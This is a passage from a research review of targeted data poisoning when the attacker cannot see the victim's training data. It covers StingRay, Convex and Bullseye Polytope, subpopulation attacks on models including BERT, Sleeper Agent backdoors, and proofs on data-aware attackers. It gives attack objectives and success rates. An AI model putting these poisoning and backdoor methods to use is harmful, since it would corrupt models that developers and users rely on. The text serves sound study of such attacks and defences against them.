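An attacker with a tenth of the victim's apps succeeded about half as often as one with all of them, and thought it had succeeded more than twice as often as it actually had. Dilution may explain most of this gap, since enough poison to fool the small surrogate can easily be too little to fool the victim's model. The attacker stops making poisons once the surrogate mislabels the target. This took 57 poisons on average, which is 0.7% of the surrogate's 8,514 training apps but only 0.07% of the victim's.

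In further tests, the attacker could change only the features declared in an app's manifest file, about 40% of all features. Dilution would explain the pattern in these tests too.

| Apps in the attacker's training set | Perceived | Actual | Average number of poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 851 | 73% | 12% | 50 |
| 8,514 | 49% | 16% | 61 |
| 85,148 | 32% | 32% | 79 |

As the attacker's training set grew, the surrogate became harder to poison, so perceived success fell. The attacker made more poison, and actual success rose.

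If this explanation is right, an attacker who knows roughly how much data the victim has could avoid some of the loss by continuing to add poison after the surrogate first mislabels the target. The limit of 425 poisons left plenty of room for this, but Suciu and colleagues didn't test it.

Attackers with little data also misjudged the side effects. With 8,514 of the victim's apps, the attack lowered the surrogate's overall performance by 10% but the victim's by only 1%. With 851 apps and limited leverage, the surrogate's performance fell by 33% and the victim's by 1%. A cautious attacker might therefore cancel an attack that the victim would hardly have noticed. Attackers can also underestimate the side effects. In the appendix to the technical report, Suciu and colleagues describe a defence that tests every training example separately. It sometimes caught poisons that the attacker had considered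 harmless, because a poison's effect can appear smaller on a sample of the training set than it is on the whole set.

### When the surrogate has seen the target

The attacker with 43,865 other apps is an exception to the general overconfidence. It perceived a 36% success rate but would have achieved 39% by launching every attempt. Launching only the attempts that worked on the surrogate gave 29%.

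The sizes of the datasets suggest a reason. The Drebin collection contains 129,013 apps, which is exactly 85,148 plus 43,865, so this attacker seems to have held every app that the victim did not train on. Suciu and colleagues chose the targets from the test set, so the attacker held those too. The researchers don't mention removing each target before training the surrogate. If they didn't, the surrogate was trained on the target itself, with the correct label "malicious". That would make it harder to fool than the victim's model, which wasn't trained on the target.

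The sample of 8,514 other apps must have come from the same 43,865 apps, so it would have contained about a fifth of the targets. This could explain part of the difference in perceived success between the two attackers with 8,514 apps (53% and 69%).

The image tests may have the same problem. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. If the victim trained on 50,000 of them and the attacker had 10,000 others, the attacker had every remaining image, including any targets from the test set.

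### Does success rise with knowledge?

Suciu and colleagues conclude from the image tests that success may not always rise with the attacker's knowledge. If the attacker launched every attempt, knowing 70% of the training set gave 76% success and knowing all of it gave 74%. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only two targets in 100, and retraining the network alone changed the full-knowledge success rate by more, from 78% to 74%.

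The choice of targets adds more uncertainty. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a newer attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, eight times for each of the nine wrong labels. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of image and label, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. An average over 100 targets therefore depends on how many easy ones it includes. In the image tests of Suciu and colleagues, the attacker aimed for the wrong label to which the surrogate assigned the highest probability. Attackers with different data may therefore have aimed for different labels on the same image, and some of those labels would have been easier to reach.

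The malware results are more precise, with a sampling error of about one percentage point in each rate. More examples of the same kind always led to higher actual success. But a large disjoint substitute can help an attacker more than a small part of the real data. An attacker with 43,865 other apps had an actual success rate of 29%, against 27% for one with 8,514 of the victim's own apps. If both had launched every attempt, the rates would have been 39% and 27%.

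In the conference talk, Suciu and colleagues say that hiding 90% of the training set halves the attack's success. The attacker in that comparison also had only a tenth as many examples to work with, so an attacker who could collect other apps would have seen a smaller drop.

### Does the poison need its base example?

Among the image attackers with some outside data, actual success fell from 69% to 62% as the number of outside images rose from 5,000 to 10,000. Suciu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the attacker with more images more often chose base images that were missing from the victim's training set. In their account, a poison fails without the support of its base example. They give the same explanation for the weaker results with disjoint malware samples.

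Their own figures do little to support this. Successful attacks on images averaged 16 or 17 poisons. If the attacker chose bases at random, about two would be missing from the victim's set with 5,000 outside images, and about three with 10,000. One more missing base seems unlikely to cause much of a drop. A difference of seven points on 100 targets could also easily arise by chance.

Perceived success also fell, from 82% to 70%. Missing base examples can't explain this fall, because the surrogate trains on all of the attacker's data, including every base example. Of the attacks that worked on the surrogate, the share that also worked on the victim rose from 84% with 5,000 outside images to 89% with 10,000. It should have fallen if missing base examples were the cause.

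In the malware tests, when the attacker held 8,514 of the victim's apps, the victim's training set contained every base example, and 39% of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the victim. When the attacker held 8,514 other apps, the victim's training set contained none of the base examples, and the share was 40%. This suggests that the poisons did not depend on the victim also training on their bases. The comparison isn't perfect, because fewer attacks worked on the surrogate when the attacker held other apps, and those may have had easier targets.

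Suciu and colleagues don't explain how a base example would help, and in a linear model its absence from the victim's training set might even strengthen the poison. Suppose training penalizes any benign app that scores above −1. If the base is in the training set, it already scores about −1, and adding ten copied features worth 0.6 in total gives the poison a score of −0.4, which must fall by 0.6 to reach −1. If the base is missing, it might score −0.7, so the poison would score −0.1 and have to fall by 0.9. The weights of the copied features will therefore fall further when the base is missing, unless the weights of the poison's other features fall enough to make up the difference.

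Poisons can work even when the victim's training set doesn't contain their base images. Shafahi and colleagues took their base images from the test set, so the victim never trained on them. When the victim retrained only the last layer of its network, a single poison was enough for each of the 1,099 targets. When the victim retrained every layer, 50 poisons succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. However, their attacker knew the network's parameters and, in the attack on all layers, blended a faint copy of the target into each poison. StingRay might therefore still depend more on the victim training on its base images.

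Suciu and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would add the same poison to two versions of the victim's training set, one with the base examples and one without. They left to future work the question of which examples a victim should keep secret.

### Sample size and overlap

The experiments come closest to isolating the effect of overlap when they compare two malware attackers with 8,514 apps each. Having none of the victim's data instead of a tenth of it lowered the actual success rate from 27% to 21%, or from 27% to 24% if the attacker launched every attempt. Even this small loss may be partly due to the targets, which the surrogate had probably already seen.

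There is no such pair at larger sizes, because no attacker held 43,865 of the victim's own apps. The attacker with 43,865 other apps had no overlap with the victim's data and about half as many examples as the attacker with full knowledge, so either difference could explain the gap between 29% and 50%. In the image tests, the attacker always had at least 70% of the victim's data, so these tests can't show how well StingRay would work against a network when the attacker has none of it.

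Smaller surrogate training sets remain common in malware research. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) notes that surrogates in earlier attacks usually used the same features as the victim's model but had a smaller training set, a different architecture, or both. For images, researchers soon began to test attackers whose data did not overlap with the victim's, in some cases giving them as much data as the victim had.

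## Deep networks trained on data the attacker never saw, 2019 to 2021

If an attacker pre-trains a surrogate feature extractor on one set of photographs and the victim pre-trains on another, the two networks turn the same image into different lists of numbers. Poison that works on the attacker's network may therefore fail on the victim's. Zhu and colleagues designed the Convex Polytope attack to tolerate this mismatch, and Aghakhani and colleagues refined it into Bullseye Polytope. Both groups also tested their attacks with surrogates trained on none of the victim's pre-training images.

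### Why feature collision fails on an unfamiliar network

Both attacks build on feature collision, the method of Shafahi and colleagues. Write φ(x) for the features that an extractor computes from an image x. To make the victim's model label a photograph of a frog (the target, x_t) as a ship, the attacker starts from a photograph of a ship (the base, x_b) and looks for the image x that minimises

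‖x − x_b‖² + μ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖².

The first term keeps the poison looking like the ship, the second pulls its features towards the frog's, and μ sets the balance between the two. The victim's linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features and picks the class with the highest score, so it will then probably give the frog the poison's label.

However, the poison's features match the frog's only under φ. Under a different extractor, the poison may lie much closer to other ships than to the frog. To address this, Zhu and colleagues trained several surrogates and made the poison collide with the target on all of them, but this never succeeded more than half of the time against any victim network.

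Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why feature collision on surrogate networks can fail against the victim's network. First, networks differ in accuracy and arrange images differently, so a collision on every surrogate doesn't imply one on the victim's network. Second, each surrogate has hundreds or thousands of features, and matching the target on all of them is too much to expect from a small change to an image. The optimisation often draws the target into the poison instead. When they altered photographs of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one hook image and almost a whole fish in another, which a human checker would notice.

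### Surrounding the target

In Convex Polytope, the attacker makes several poisons whose features surround the target's, so no single poison has to match the target. With two poisons, the target's features should lie on the line segment between theirs, and with three, inside the triangle they form. For any number of poisons, such a region is called a convex polytope.

The reason this works is short. Suppose a linear classifier prefers "ship" to "frog" whenever w·φ(x) + b is positive, and this holds for every poison x_1, …, x_k. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights c_j that are at least 0 and sum to 1, then

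w·φ(x_t) + b = Σ_j c_j (w·φ(x_j) + b) > 0,

so the classifier prefers "ship" for the target as well. The same argument applies to every other class. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse: if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

With m surrogates φ_1, …, φ_m, the attacker chooses the poisons and the weights to minimise

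½ Σ_i ‖φ_i(x_t) − Σ_j c_ij φ_i(x_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖²,

while changing no pixel by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The division stops surrogates with large feature values from dominating the sum. The weights c_ij can differ between surrogates, so the target may lie near one poison on one network and near another poison on the next.

The guarantee will almost never apply exactly on the victim's network. Five poisons span a region of at most four dimensions, in a feature space with hundreds, and any mismatch between the networks will push the target out of that region. Zhu and colleagues therefore also argue that a target close enough to the polytope will usually still get the poisons' label, and that more of the feature space lies close to a polytope than to a single point.

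The argument also depends on the victim's classifier labeling the poisons as the attacker intends. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, it did so for about 84% of them.

### Centring the target

Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that Convex Polytope has no reason to move the target any further once it is just inside the polytope, because the quantity being minimised is already zero. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge. Bullseye Polytope fixes every weight at 1/k, and the attacker minimises

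(1/2m) Σ_i ‖φ_i(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ_i(x_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖²,

which is smallest when the target sits at the average of the poisons.

A toy case with one feature and two poisons shows the difference. The target's feature is 0 on the surrogate. Suppose that on the victim's network the first poison's feature is 0.2 higher, the second's is 0.1 lower and the target's is 0.3 lower.

| Attack | Poisons on the surrogate | Poisons on the victim's network | Is the target (−0.3) between them? |
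|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and −0.1 | No |
| Convex Polytope, target near the edge | −0.1 and 1.9 | 0.1 and 1.8 | No |
| Bullseye Polytope | −1 and 1 | −0.8 and 0.9 | Yes |

A target outside the interval may still get the label "ship", but this is no longer guaranteed. Bullseye's formula doesn't require the poisons to be apart, since two poisons at 0 also average 0, but small changes to photographs of ships are unlikely to put both poisons there.

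To check that the improvement came from centring, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more even, especially against architectures the attacker had no surrogate for. Fixing the weights also avoids the search for them that Convex Polytope requires, which cut the time to make five poisons with 18 surrogates from about 17 hours to 47 minutes.

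### Success rates with and without overlap

Both groups ran their overlap tests on CIFAR-10. The victims kept a pre-trained feature extractor fixed and trained a linear classifier on 500 further images. Five of the 500 (1%) were poisoned images of ships, and the targets were 50 images of frogs, attacked one at a time. Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the results over eight victim architectures, six of which the attacker also used for surrogate models.

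At each step of making the poison, both attacks use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates to imitate a larger collection of networks. Bullseye Polytope works even better if the attacker averages the features over three or five random draws, labeled "3 draws" and "5 draws" in the table.

| Victim's images in each class | Surrogates' images in each class | Overlap (share of either set) | Attack success rate |
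|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,800 | 1 to 4,800 | 100% | Convex Polytope 37%; Bullseye 42.5%; Bullseye with 3 draws 47% |
| 1 to 2,400 | 1,201 to 3,600 | 50% | Bullseye ahead of Convex Polytope by 5.8 points; by 8.6 with 3 draws; by 9.3 with 5 |
| 1 to 2,400 | 2,401 to 4,800 | 0% | 20–25% for both attacks |

The top row shows rates after 800 steps of optimisation, and the middle row shows leads averaged over up to 4,000 steps.

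Without any overlap, the attacks succeeded roughly half as often as with full overlap. Some of this drop may be due to training set size, because the networks in the bottom row trained on half as many images as those in the top row. The lower two rows are a fairer comparison because all their networks trained on 24,000 images and only the overlap differs. Aghakhani and colleagues describe the success rates without overlap as much lower, so overlap itself seems to matter.

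Centring the target helped about as much at half overlap as at full overlap, where the version with three draws led by 7.4 points on average. It helped very little without overlap. One possible reason, which Aghakhani and colleagues don't test, is that the victim's features then differ so much from the surrogates' that the target lands well outside the polytope, whether or not it was centred for the surrogates.

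Zhu and colleagues kept the surrogates' training images fixed and varied the victim's. Two of their settings are labelled 50%. The one in which the victim's and surrogates' training sets are the same size matches the half-overlap test of Aghakhani and colleagues, except that the roles of victim and attacker are swapped.

With no overlap, Convex Polytope still worked on some of the frogs, even against architectures that were not among the surrogates. It worked better against large networks like DenseNet121 than against small ones like MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit more to their training data, but also conclude that the attack remains powerful as long as the victim's model generalises well. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because overfitting to images the attacker doesn't have should make a network harder to predict.

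### Different data or just a different network?

Two networks trained on identical data also have different features, because training starts from random parameters. Results on a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) suggest that this difference alone can reduce the attacker's success more than missing data does. In that benchmark, the attacker has a single surrogate and can change each pixel by only about 0.03. The feature extractors are pre-trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and the victim fine-tunes on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poison.

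When the victim used the attacker's exact network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time. Aghakhani and colleagues then tried the same poisons on a network of the same design with different parameters, and success fell to 10%. For Convex Polytope, it fell from 33% to 7%.

The 20–25% success rate without overlap is higher than Bullseye's rate in this benchmark against an unfamiliar network of the same design. The attacker in the overlap tests had 18 surrogates and could change the pixels about three times as much, which probably explains most of the difference. An attacker who can't see the victim's data may gain more from training many varied surrogates than from obtaining a few more of the victim's images, although neither group compared the two directly.

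### The victim's other data set

As in the tests of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker in Bullseye Polytope starts from five ship photographs in the victim's fine-tuning set but knows nothing else about that set. If the altered versions replace the originals, this attacker is in the same position as someone who contributes five ship photographs of their own to the victim's collection. The tests do not cover an attacker whose photographs come from a different source than the victim's. In a separate experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues took their targets from another dataset, of cars photographed from all sides, but the surrogates and victims there shared all their pre-training images.

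The unseen fine-tuning images were the main obstacle. When Aghakhani and colleagues examined failed attacks, they usually found correctly labelled frogs close enough to the target to keep its label correct. In most of these cases, the victim's model also labelled a few of the poisoned ships "frog". Adding more poisoned images helped a lot, but raising the limit on pixel changes from 0.05 to 0.3 increased success only from 40% to 43%.

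| Number of poisons among the 500 images | Success of Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 42.5% |
| 7 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 57.75% |

An attacker who can't see how many lookalikes protect the target can therefore compensate by adding more poisoned examples, at least when the fine-tuning set is this small. These figures come from tests with full overlap in pre-training, and the result may not hold without it.

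The choice of classes also affects the results. Over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets each, Bullseye Polytope with three draws succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 47% for the 50 frogs. It succeeded only 16% of the time when the attacker wanted the target labelled "airplane". Both groups ran their overlap tests only on the pair of frogs and ships.

They also did not test overlap when the victim retrains every layer during fine-tuning. The basic version of Convex Polytope almost always fails in this setting because the features shift as the victim trains. Zhu and colleagues raised its success rate to over 60% against architectures that the attacker had surrogates for by surrounding the target in several layers at once. Bullseye Polytope with three draws did 27 points better on average. However, all of these surrogates were trained on the victim's pre-training images.

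### Mislabelled examples from a separate sample

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) attacked models in which every layer is trained on the poisoned data, and gave the attacker none of the victim's examples. The attacker wants the model to fail on a subpopulation, which is a group of similar inputs such as one sort of airplane photograph, and to work normally on everything else.

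They split the training data into two halves with no example in common, one for the victim and one for the attacker. The attacker's half serves three purposes:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on it, computes the surrogate's features for every example and sorts the examples into 100 clusters. Each cluster is a candidate subpopulation.
2. The attacker uses the surrogate to find the wrong label that fits the chosen cluster worst.
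3. The attacker copies examples from that cluster, gives them the wrong label and sends them to the victim.

The poison is not clean-label, so the attacker must control labels but doesn't have to match any features precisely. The table shows results with as many poisons as clean examples in the subpopulation. The last column is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the five worst-hit subpopulations.

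| Data | Examples in each half | Victim's model | Poisons, on average | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25,000 | Small network, trained from scratch | 121 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25,000 | VGG-16, pre-trained on public images | 181 | 61.6 |
| Photographs of faces | 7,000 | VGG-16, pre-trained on public images | 38 | 38.5 |
| Film reviews | 12,500 | BERT, a pre-trained language model | 136 | 12.9 |

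On inputs outside the subpopulation, accuracy fell by at most 3 points on average. With twice as much poison, the drop for the film reviews grew to 30 points.

These figures somewhat overstate what a real attacker could expect, because the researchers picked the five worst-hit subpopulations after measuring the damage to the victim's model. An attacker would have to choose one beforehand, using only the surrogate.

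A theorem in the same paper helps explain why a separate sample can be enough. The theorem assumes an idealised learner that chooses a label for each subpopulation separately. If the smallest subpopulation makes up a share s of the distribution and the victim has n clean examples, then fewer than 2sn poisons suffice with probability at least 1 − exp(−sn/2). For a subpopulation with an expected 100 clean examples, 200 poisons would almost certainly be enough. The attacker only has to outvote the clean examples, and so needs to know only how many there are, which a substitute sample can estimate well. Real networks are harder to poison than this learner. Even with twice as many poisons as clean examples, no subpopulation fell to 0% accuracy.

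Jagielski and colleagues didn't repeat the attack with the victim's own half of the data, so they didn't measure how much the attacker lost by not having it. They did measure the loss from an unfamiliar architecture. When the attacker found the clusters with a ResNet-50 network and the victim used VGG-16, accuracy on the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 subpopulations fell by an average of 16 points instead of 62. Images that form a tight group under one network's features may be scattered under another's. The same problem defeats feature collision.

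### Gradient matching, with the data known

Other researchers looked for clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch, which have no fixed extractor to target. The most successful method was gradient matching. A gradient gives the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. The attacker alters the poisons so that training on them moves the parameters in the direction that would make the model do what the attacker wants.

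Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, used this method to plant backdoors. They describe a strict setting in which the attacker has no access to the victim's parameters, architecture or training procedure. But the attacker has the training set, and uses it to train the surrogate, to pick the images with the largest gradients as poisons, and to retrain the surrogate several times on the poisoned set while crafting the poisons. Without the retraining, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 63%. An attacker without the victim's data would need substitute data for all of these steps.

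The experiments varied the architecture, not the data. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 85% of the time when the surrogate and the victim's model were both ResNet-18 networks. Poison made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time against other architectures. With four surrogates, none of which shared the victim's architecture, the average success rate was 54%.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2020), in which Guo and Liu present an attack called BlackCard, assumes that the attacker's surrogate is weaker than the victim's model. Souri and colleagues also tested this case by making their own poison on VGG11, an older design, and using it against ResNet-18, where it succeeded 57% of the time. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded against VGG11 only 32% of the time. *MetaPoison* also reports that poison can transfer better in one direction than in the other.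 A weak surrogate is therefore not always a handicap, but this result concerns only the model, because the attacker in *Sleeper Agent* still had the training data.

Later re-tests of these attacks have kept similar assumptions. Xu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the success of gradient matching varies greatly between targets, made their poison from clean training images. *SAGE* (2026) tests its proposed defence against Bullseye Polytope with an attacker who knows the exact feature extractor that the victim will fine-tune, and so needs neither surrogates nor substitute data. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but it gives little evidence of how well Bullseye would work for an outsider.

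### When more overlap doesn't help

The overlap tests for Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope covered only a few settings. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) ran a much finer comparison in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, but for evasion attacks, which alter inputs at test time. The attacker still needs a surrogate model, so the same question arises about its training data.

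The researchers gave the surrogate and the victim's model the same architecture and equally large training sets. They varied the share of training images the two models had in common, from 0% to 100%, and how many classes they shared. The attacker altered images to mislead the surrogate, and the researchers measured how much the victim's accuracy fell on those images.

| Data | Correlation between shared images and success |
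|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack did better when the two models' training sets shared no images than when they shared all of them. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory that explains this. The correlations show the direction and consistency of the trend but not how much the attacker's success changes. The percentage of shared images covers only the classes that both models learn, so two models with half their classes in common and 100% shared images would have about 50% of either training set in common.

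Unknown classes appear to cause much of the irregularity. The attack may exploit a mistake that is easy to cause in the surrogate, such as confusing two breeds of dog, but this is useless unless the victim's model has both breeds as classes. Richards and colleagues changed the attack so that, at every step, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, success then rose steadily with the proportion of shared images and hardly depended on the number of shared classes. An attacker could estimate the lowest success rate to expect by testing this version on two models of their own whose training data share no images and few classes.

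In the poisoning tests, the attacker and victim had the same ten classes, so this source of confusion was absent. That may be one reason missing data hurt Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 but seemed to help the test-time attack on the same photographs. The size of the changes may be another. Richards and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, three times the limit in the Bullseye tests, and changes that large may fool a network even if the surrogate does not closely resemble it.

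## Proofs about attackers who know only the distribution, 2020 to 2025

Most of the experiments on partial knowledge changed more than one thing at a time, but a proof can isolate the effect of seeing the clean training data. Deng and colleagues gave what they believe is the first such proof for poisoning. They constructed a problem in which a data-aware attacker almost always succeeds and a data-oblivious one almost always fails. Soon afterwards, other researchers began to prove that a victim can remove nearly all the benefit of seeing the data by slightly changing how it trains.

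### The two games

The victim wants to know which of many recorded features influence an outcome, for example which of several thousand measurements affect how ill a patient becomes. The attacker wants the victim to select the wrong features. Deng and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants an irrelevant measurement to look important so that it can advertise a medicine.

They define the data-oblivious attack as a game with four steps:

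1. The attacker, who knows the distribution and the victim's algorithm, writes k poison records.
2. The victim draws n clean records from the distribution.
3. The victim runs the algorithm on the clean records alone, and again on the clean records and the poison together.
4. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

The data-aware game is the same, except that the first two steps are in reverse order and the victim shows the attacker the clean records. Any difference in the best attacker's success must therefore come from seeing those records. Both games limit the size of the numbers in a poison record, because otherwise one record with an enormous value could determine the result.

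The data-oblivious attacker in this game knows more than most real outsiders would. Knowing the exact distribution includes knowing which features really matter.

### How poison adds a feature

The victim uses LASSO, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (y − θ·x)² + 2λ Σ |θ_j|,

where the first sum runs over the records, x holds a record's features and y is its outcome. Because of the second term, a feature gets a weight other than zero only if it explains enough of the outcome. To see how much is enough, define the score of an unselected feature j as

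s_j = Σ x_j (y − θ·x),

which measures how well the feature happens to match what the selected features leave unexplained. LASSO leaves the feature out as long as its score lies between −λ and λ.

This suggests a simple attack in which the attacker writes k records with feature j set to 1, all other features set to 0 and an outcome of 1. While feature j has zero weight, the model predicts 0 for these records, so each adds 1 to the score and has no effect on the other weights. LASSO selects the feature once k reaches λ − s_j. Deng and colleagues show that this is close to the best way to make LASSO select a chosen feature.

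The poison records themselves don't depend on the clean data. An attacker who sees the data gains only by choosing a better j.

### A worked case

Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant features, whose scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 7, and that λ is 32. Without poison, LASSO will almost never select any of them. If the attacker can add 14 records, they can easily make LASSO select any feature with a score of at least 18. Each feature has about a 0.5% chance of such a score.

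An attacker who sees the data can check all 1,000 scores, and the chance that at least one is high enough is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. An attacker who hasn't seen the data has no reason to prefer one irrelevant feature to another and has to pick one in advance, which succeeds 0.5% of the time.

Spreading the poison over several features makes the attack less likely to succeed. With seven records for each of two features, the attack can succeed only if one of the two has a score of 25, and the chance of that is below 0.04%.

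The gap between the two attackers' success rates depends on the number of irrelevant features. The attacker who sees the data succeeds only 39% of the time with 100 irrelevant features and 5% of the time with ten, while the attacker who knows only the distribution succeeds 0.5% of the time in both cases.

### The separation theorem

Deng and colleagues prove that the gap between data-aware and data-oblivious attackers can be arbitrarily large. For any number of poison records and any two success rates, say 1% and 99%, there is a feature-selection problem in which LASSO finds the right features with high probability without poison, no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time, and some data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time.

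The proof needs a distribution with two properties. The first is that samples from it usually contain an unstable feature, one that LASSO leaves out but that k poison records can bring in. The second is resilience, which means that no single set of k poison records works on more than a small share of the samples. If both hold, an attacker who sees the sample can find and attack the unstable feature, but an attacker who has to commit to one set of poison records will usually fail.

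Normally distributed features can have both properties. The chance that a particular irrelevant feature is unstable is small, but it doesn't depend on how many other features there are, so as the number of features grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one is unstable. Resilience follows from the limit on the size of a poison record. To add a feature, the attacker must concentrate poison on it, and the limit prevents the attacker from doing this for many features at once. Knowing the distribution doesn't help the attacker choose among the irrelevant features, because they all have the same distribution.

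The argument depends on the symmetry, because if some irrelevant features were weak in most samples, an attacker could find them from the distribution or from substitute data.

### Experiments with partial knowledge

To test the theory, Deng and colleagues generated 300 records with 500,000 normally distributed features. They showed the attacker a random part of the records, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, with 30 random draws at each level. The attacker picked the feature that looked most unstable in that part, and they counted how many poison records it took to add the feature to the victim's model. The attacker needed far more poison records when it saw none of the data than when it saw all of it, and the number fell gradually as it saw more.

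In the worked case, an attacker who sees all the data typically finds a feature that takes 10 poison records to add, while one who sees none typically needs 32 records. An attacker who sees half the data can find a feature with a high score in that half, but its score in the other half is as likely to be negative as positive, so this attacker typically needs 16. Seeing half the data often isn't enough to find the weakest feature, but it still gives most of the reduction in poison records that seeing all of it would.

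Results on real data were mixed. On two sets of gene measurements, one from 187 smokers with 19,993 genes and the other from 171 patients with 5,748, an attacker who knew half of the records still could not identify the weakest feature. Deng and colleagues attribute this to noise. They also report that knowing 20% of a data set sometimes gave the attacker little advantage over knowing none. The worked case suggests a larger advantage, possibly because it assumes the attacker already knows the relevant features and their weights. With a few dozen patients and thousands of genes, an attacker's own LASSO model may select different genes from the victim's.

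On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel served as a feature, the amount of poison the attacker needed fell faster than on the gene data as the attacker saw more of the data. Deng and colleagues point out that the MNIST images are less noisy. Some pixels may be weak in almost any sample of digits, in which case a substitute dataset with no examples in common with the victim's would reveal them too. In the gene data, which features are weak seems to depend more on the particular sample, and no substitute can reveal that.

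The attacker with 0% knowledge picked a feature at random. Random choice is the best possible strategy on the artificial data, where the features are interchangeable, but on real data an attacker who knew the distribution might do better. The left end of the real-data curves may therefore make the benefit of hiding only the sample look larger than it is.

The theorem is also consistent with the earlier result of Xiao and colleagues, whose attack on LASSO worked about as well with substitute data as with the victim's own, because they had only 114 features and wanted to raise the overall error rate.

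### A second separation, for classification

In an appendix, Deng and colleagues give a similar result for a classifier. The inputs are points in a plane, and a straight line through the origin separates the two classes. The victim picks the line that misclassifies the fewest training points. If there are ε poison points for every clean point, a data-aware attacker can cause an error rate proportional to ε, while a data-oblivious attacker can cause an average error rate of at most about 2ε². With 1,000 clean points and 100 poison points, these error rates are roughly 10% and at most about 2%.

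The smaller figure arises because poison can shift the line only slightly, so only poison points close to the true line have any effect. If the attacker doesn't know the true line's direction, a fraction of about 2ε of the poison will land close enough, which leaves 20 useful points out of 100.

However, this attacker has to choose the poison without knowing either the sample or the direction of the true line, and the theorem averages over all possible directions. In the feature-selection game, by contrast, the attacker knows the distribution completely.

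An attacker who knew the true line but had seen none of the clean points could do nearly as much damage as one who had seen them all. Suppose this attacker puts all 100 poison points, with wrong labels, where the true line would have to turn by 8% of a half-turn to get past them. The true line misclassifies all 100 poison points, but a line turned just past them misclassifies only about 80 clean points, so the victim will choose the turned line and get about 8% of new inputs wrong.

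The experiment accompanying the theorem supports this reading. Deng and colleagues compared a data-aware attack with three oblivious attacks that used random points with random labels. Only the data-aware attack consistently raised the error. But their formula for the data-aware poison uses only the true line and the amount of poison, so an attacker with a decent substitute sample could have made almost the same poison.

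Deng and colleagues prove that seeing the data helps attackers more when they delete examples than when they add them. An attacker who sees the points can delete all those near the true line, leaving the victim unsure where the line is. An attacker who can't see the points can only reduce the size of the victim's sample.

### An apparent contradiction

Statisticians had long studied the same two kinds of attacker under the names "adaptive" (data-aware) and "oblivious". In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) proved that if attackers can only add examples, a victim can always find a way of training that makes the two kinds equally dangerous. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) extended the proof to every standard type of corruption, including deleting examples and changing labels.

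The method applies to any algorithm that works on n examples. The victim collects a larger set of m examples, lets the attacker see and poison it, then picks n of them at random and runs the algorithm on those. The attacker knows all m examples but can't know which n the victim will use.

An example from Blanc and colleagues shows why the victim may have to change its algorithm. Suppose an algorithm counts the heads in a long series of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the count is a multiple of 100. An attacker who must choose the poison in advance can hardly change the chance of a "yes", which is about 1%. An attacker who sees the flips can count the heads and add enough to reach the next multiple. But if the algorithm counts only a random part of the flips, this attacker can't control the count.

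Blanc and colleagues also identify a large class of algorithms that need no such change. These algorithms use only averages over the data, each rounded to a fixed precision. As with linear regression, such averages hardly differ between large samples. The number of examples required for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of averages, but the artificial data of Deng and colleagues had 300 records for 500,000 features.

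In Blanc and Valiant's proof, an attacker who hasn't seen the data makes up for it by choosing a strategy at random. Suppose the data are coin flips and the attacker may change half of them. An attacker who sees the flips can turn them all into heads or all into tails, whichever is more common. If the victim then picks two flips at random, they always match. No fixed strategy has the same effect, because "all heads" never gives two tails. But an attacker who hasn't seen the data could toss a coin to choose between "all heads" and "all tails", and the victim would get the same results. Blanc and Valiant prove in general that if the victim picks examples at random from a large enough set, a data-aware attacker can do almost nothing that a data-oblivious attacker couldn't do by choosing at random among several strategies. At least one of those strategies must be as good as their average, so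 the data-oblivious attacker can use that one every time.

### How a separation and an equivalence can both hold

Deng and colleagues compare two attackers against the same algorithm and the same amount of data, whereas in the equivalence result, the victim can change both. Blanc and colleagues discuss the separation and say that the LASSO method would succeed against data-aware attackers if it first picked its records at random from a larger set.

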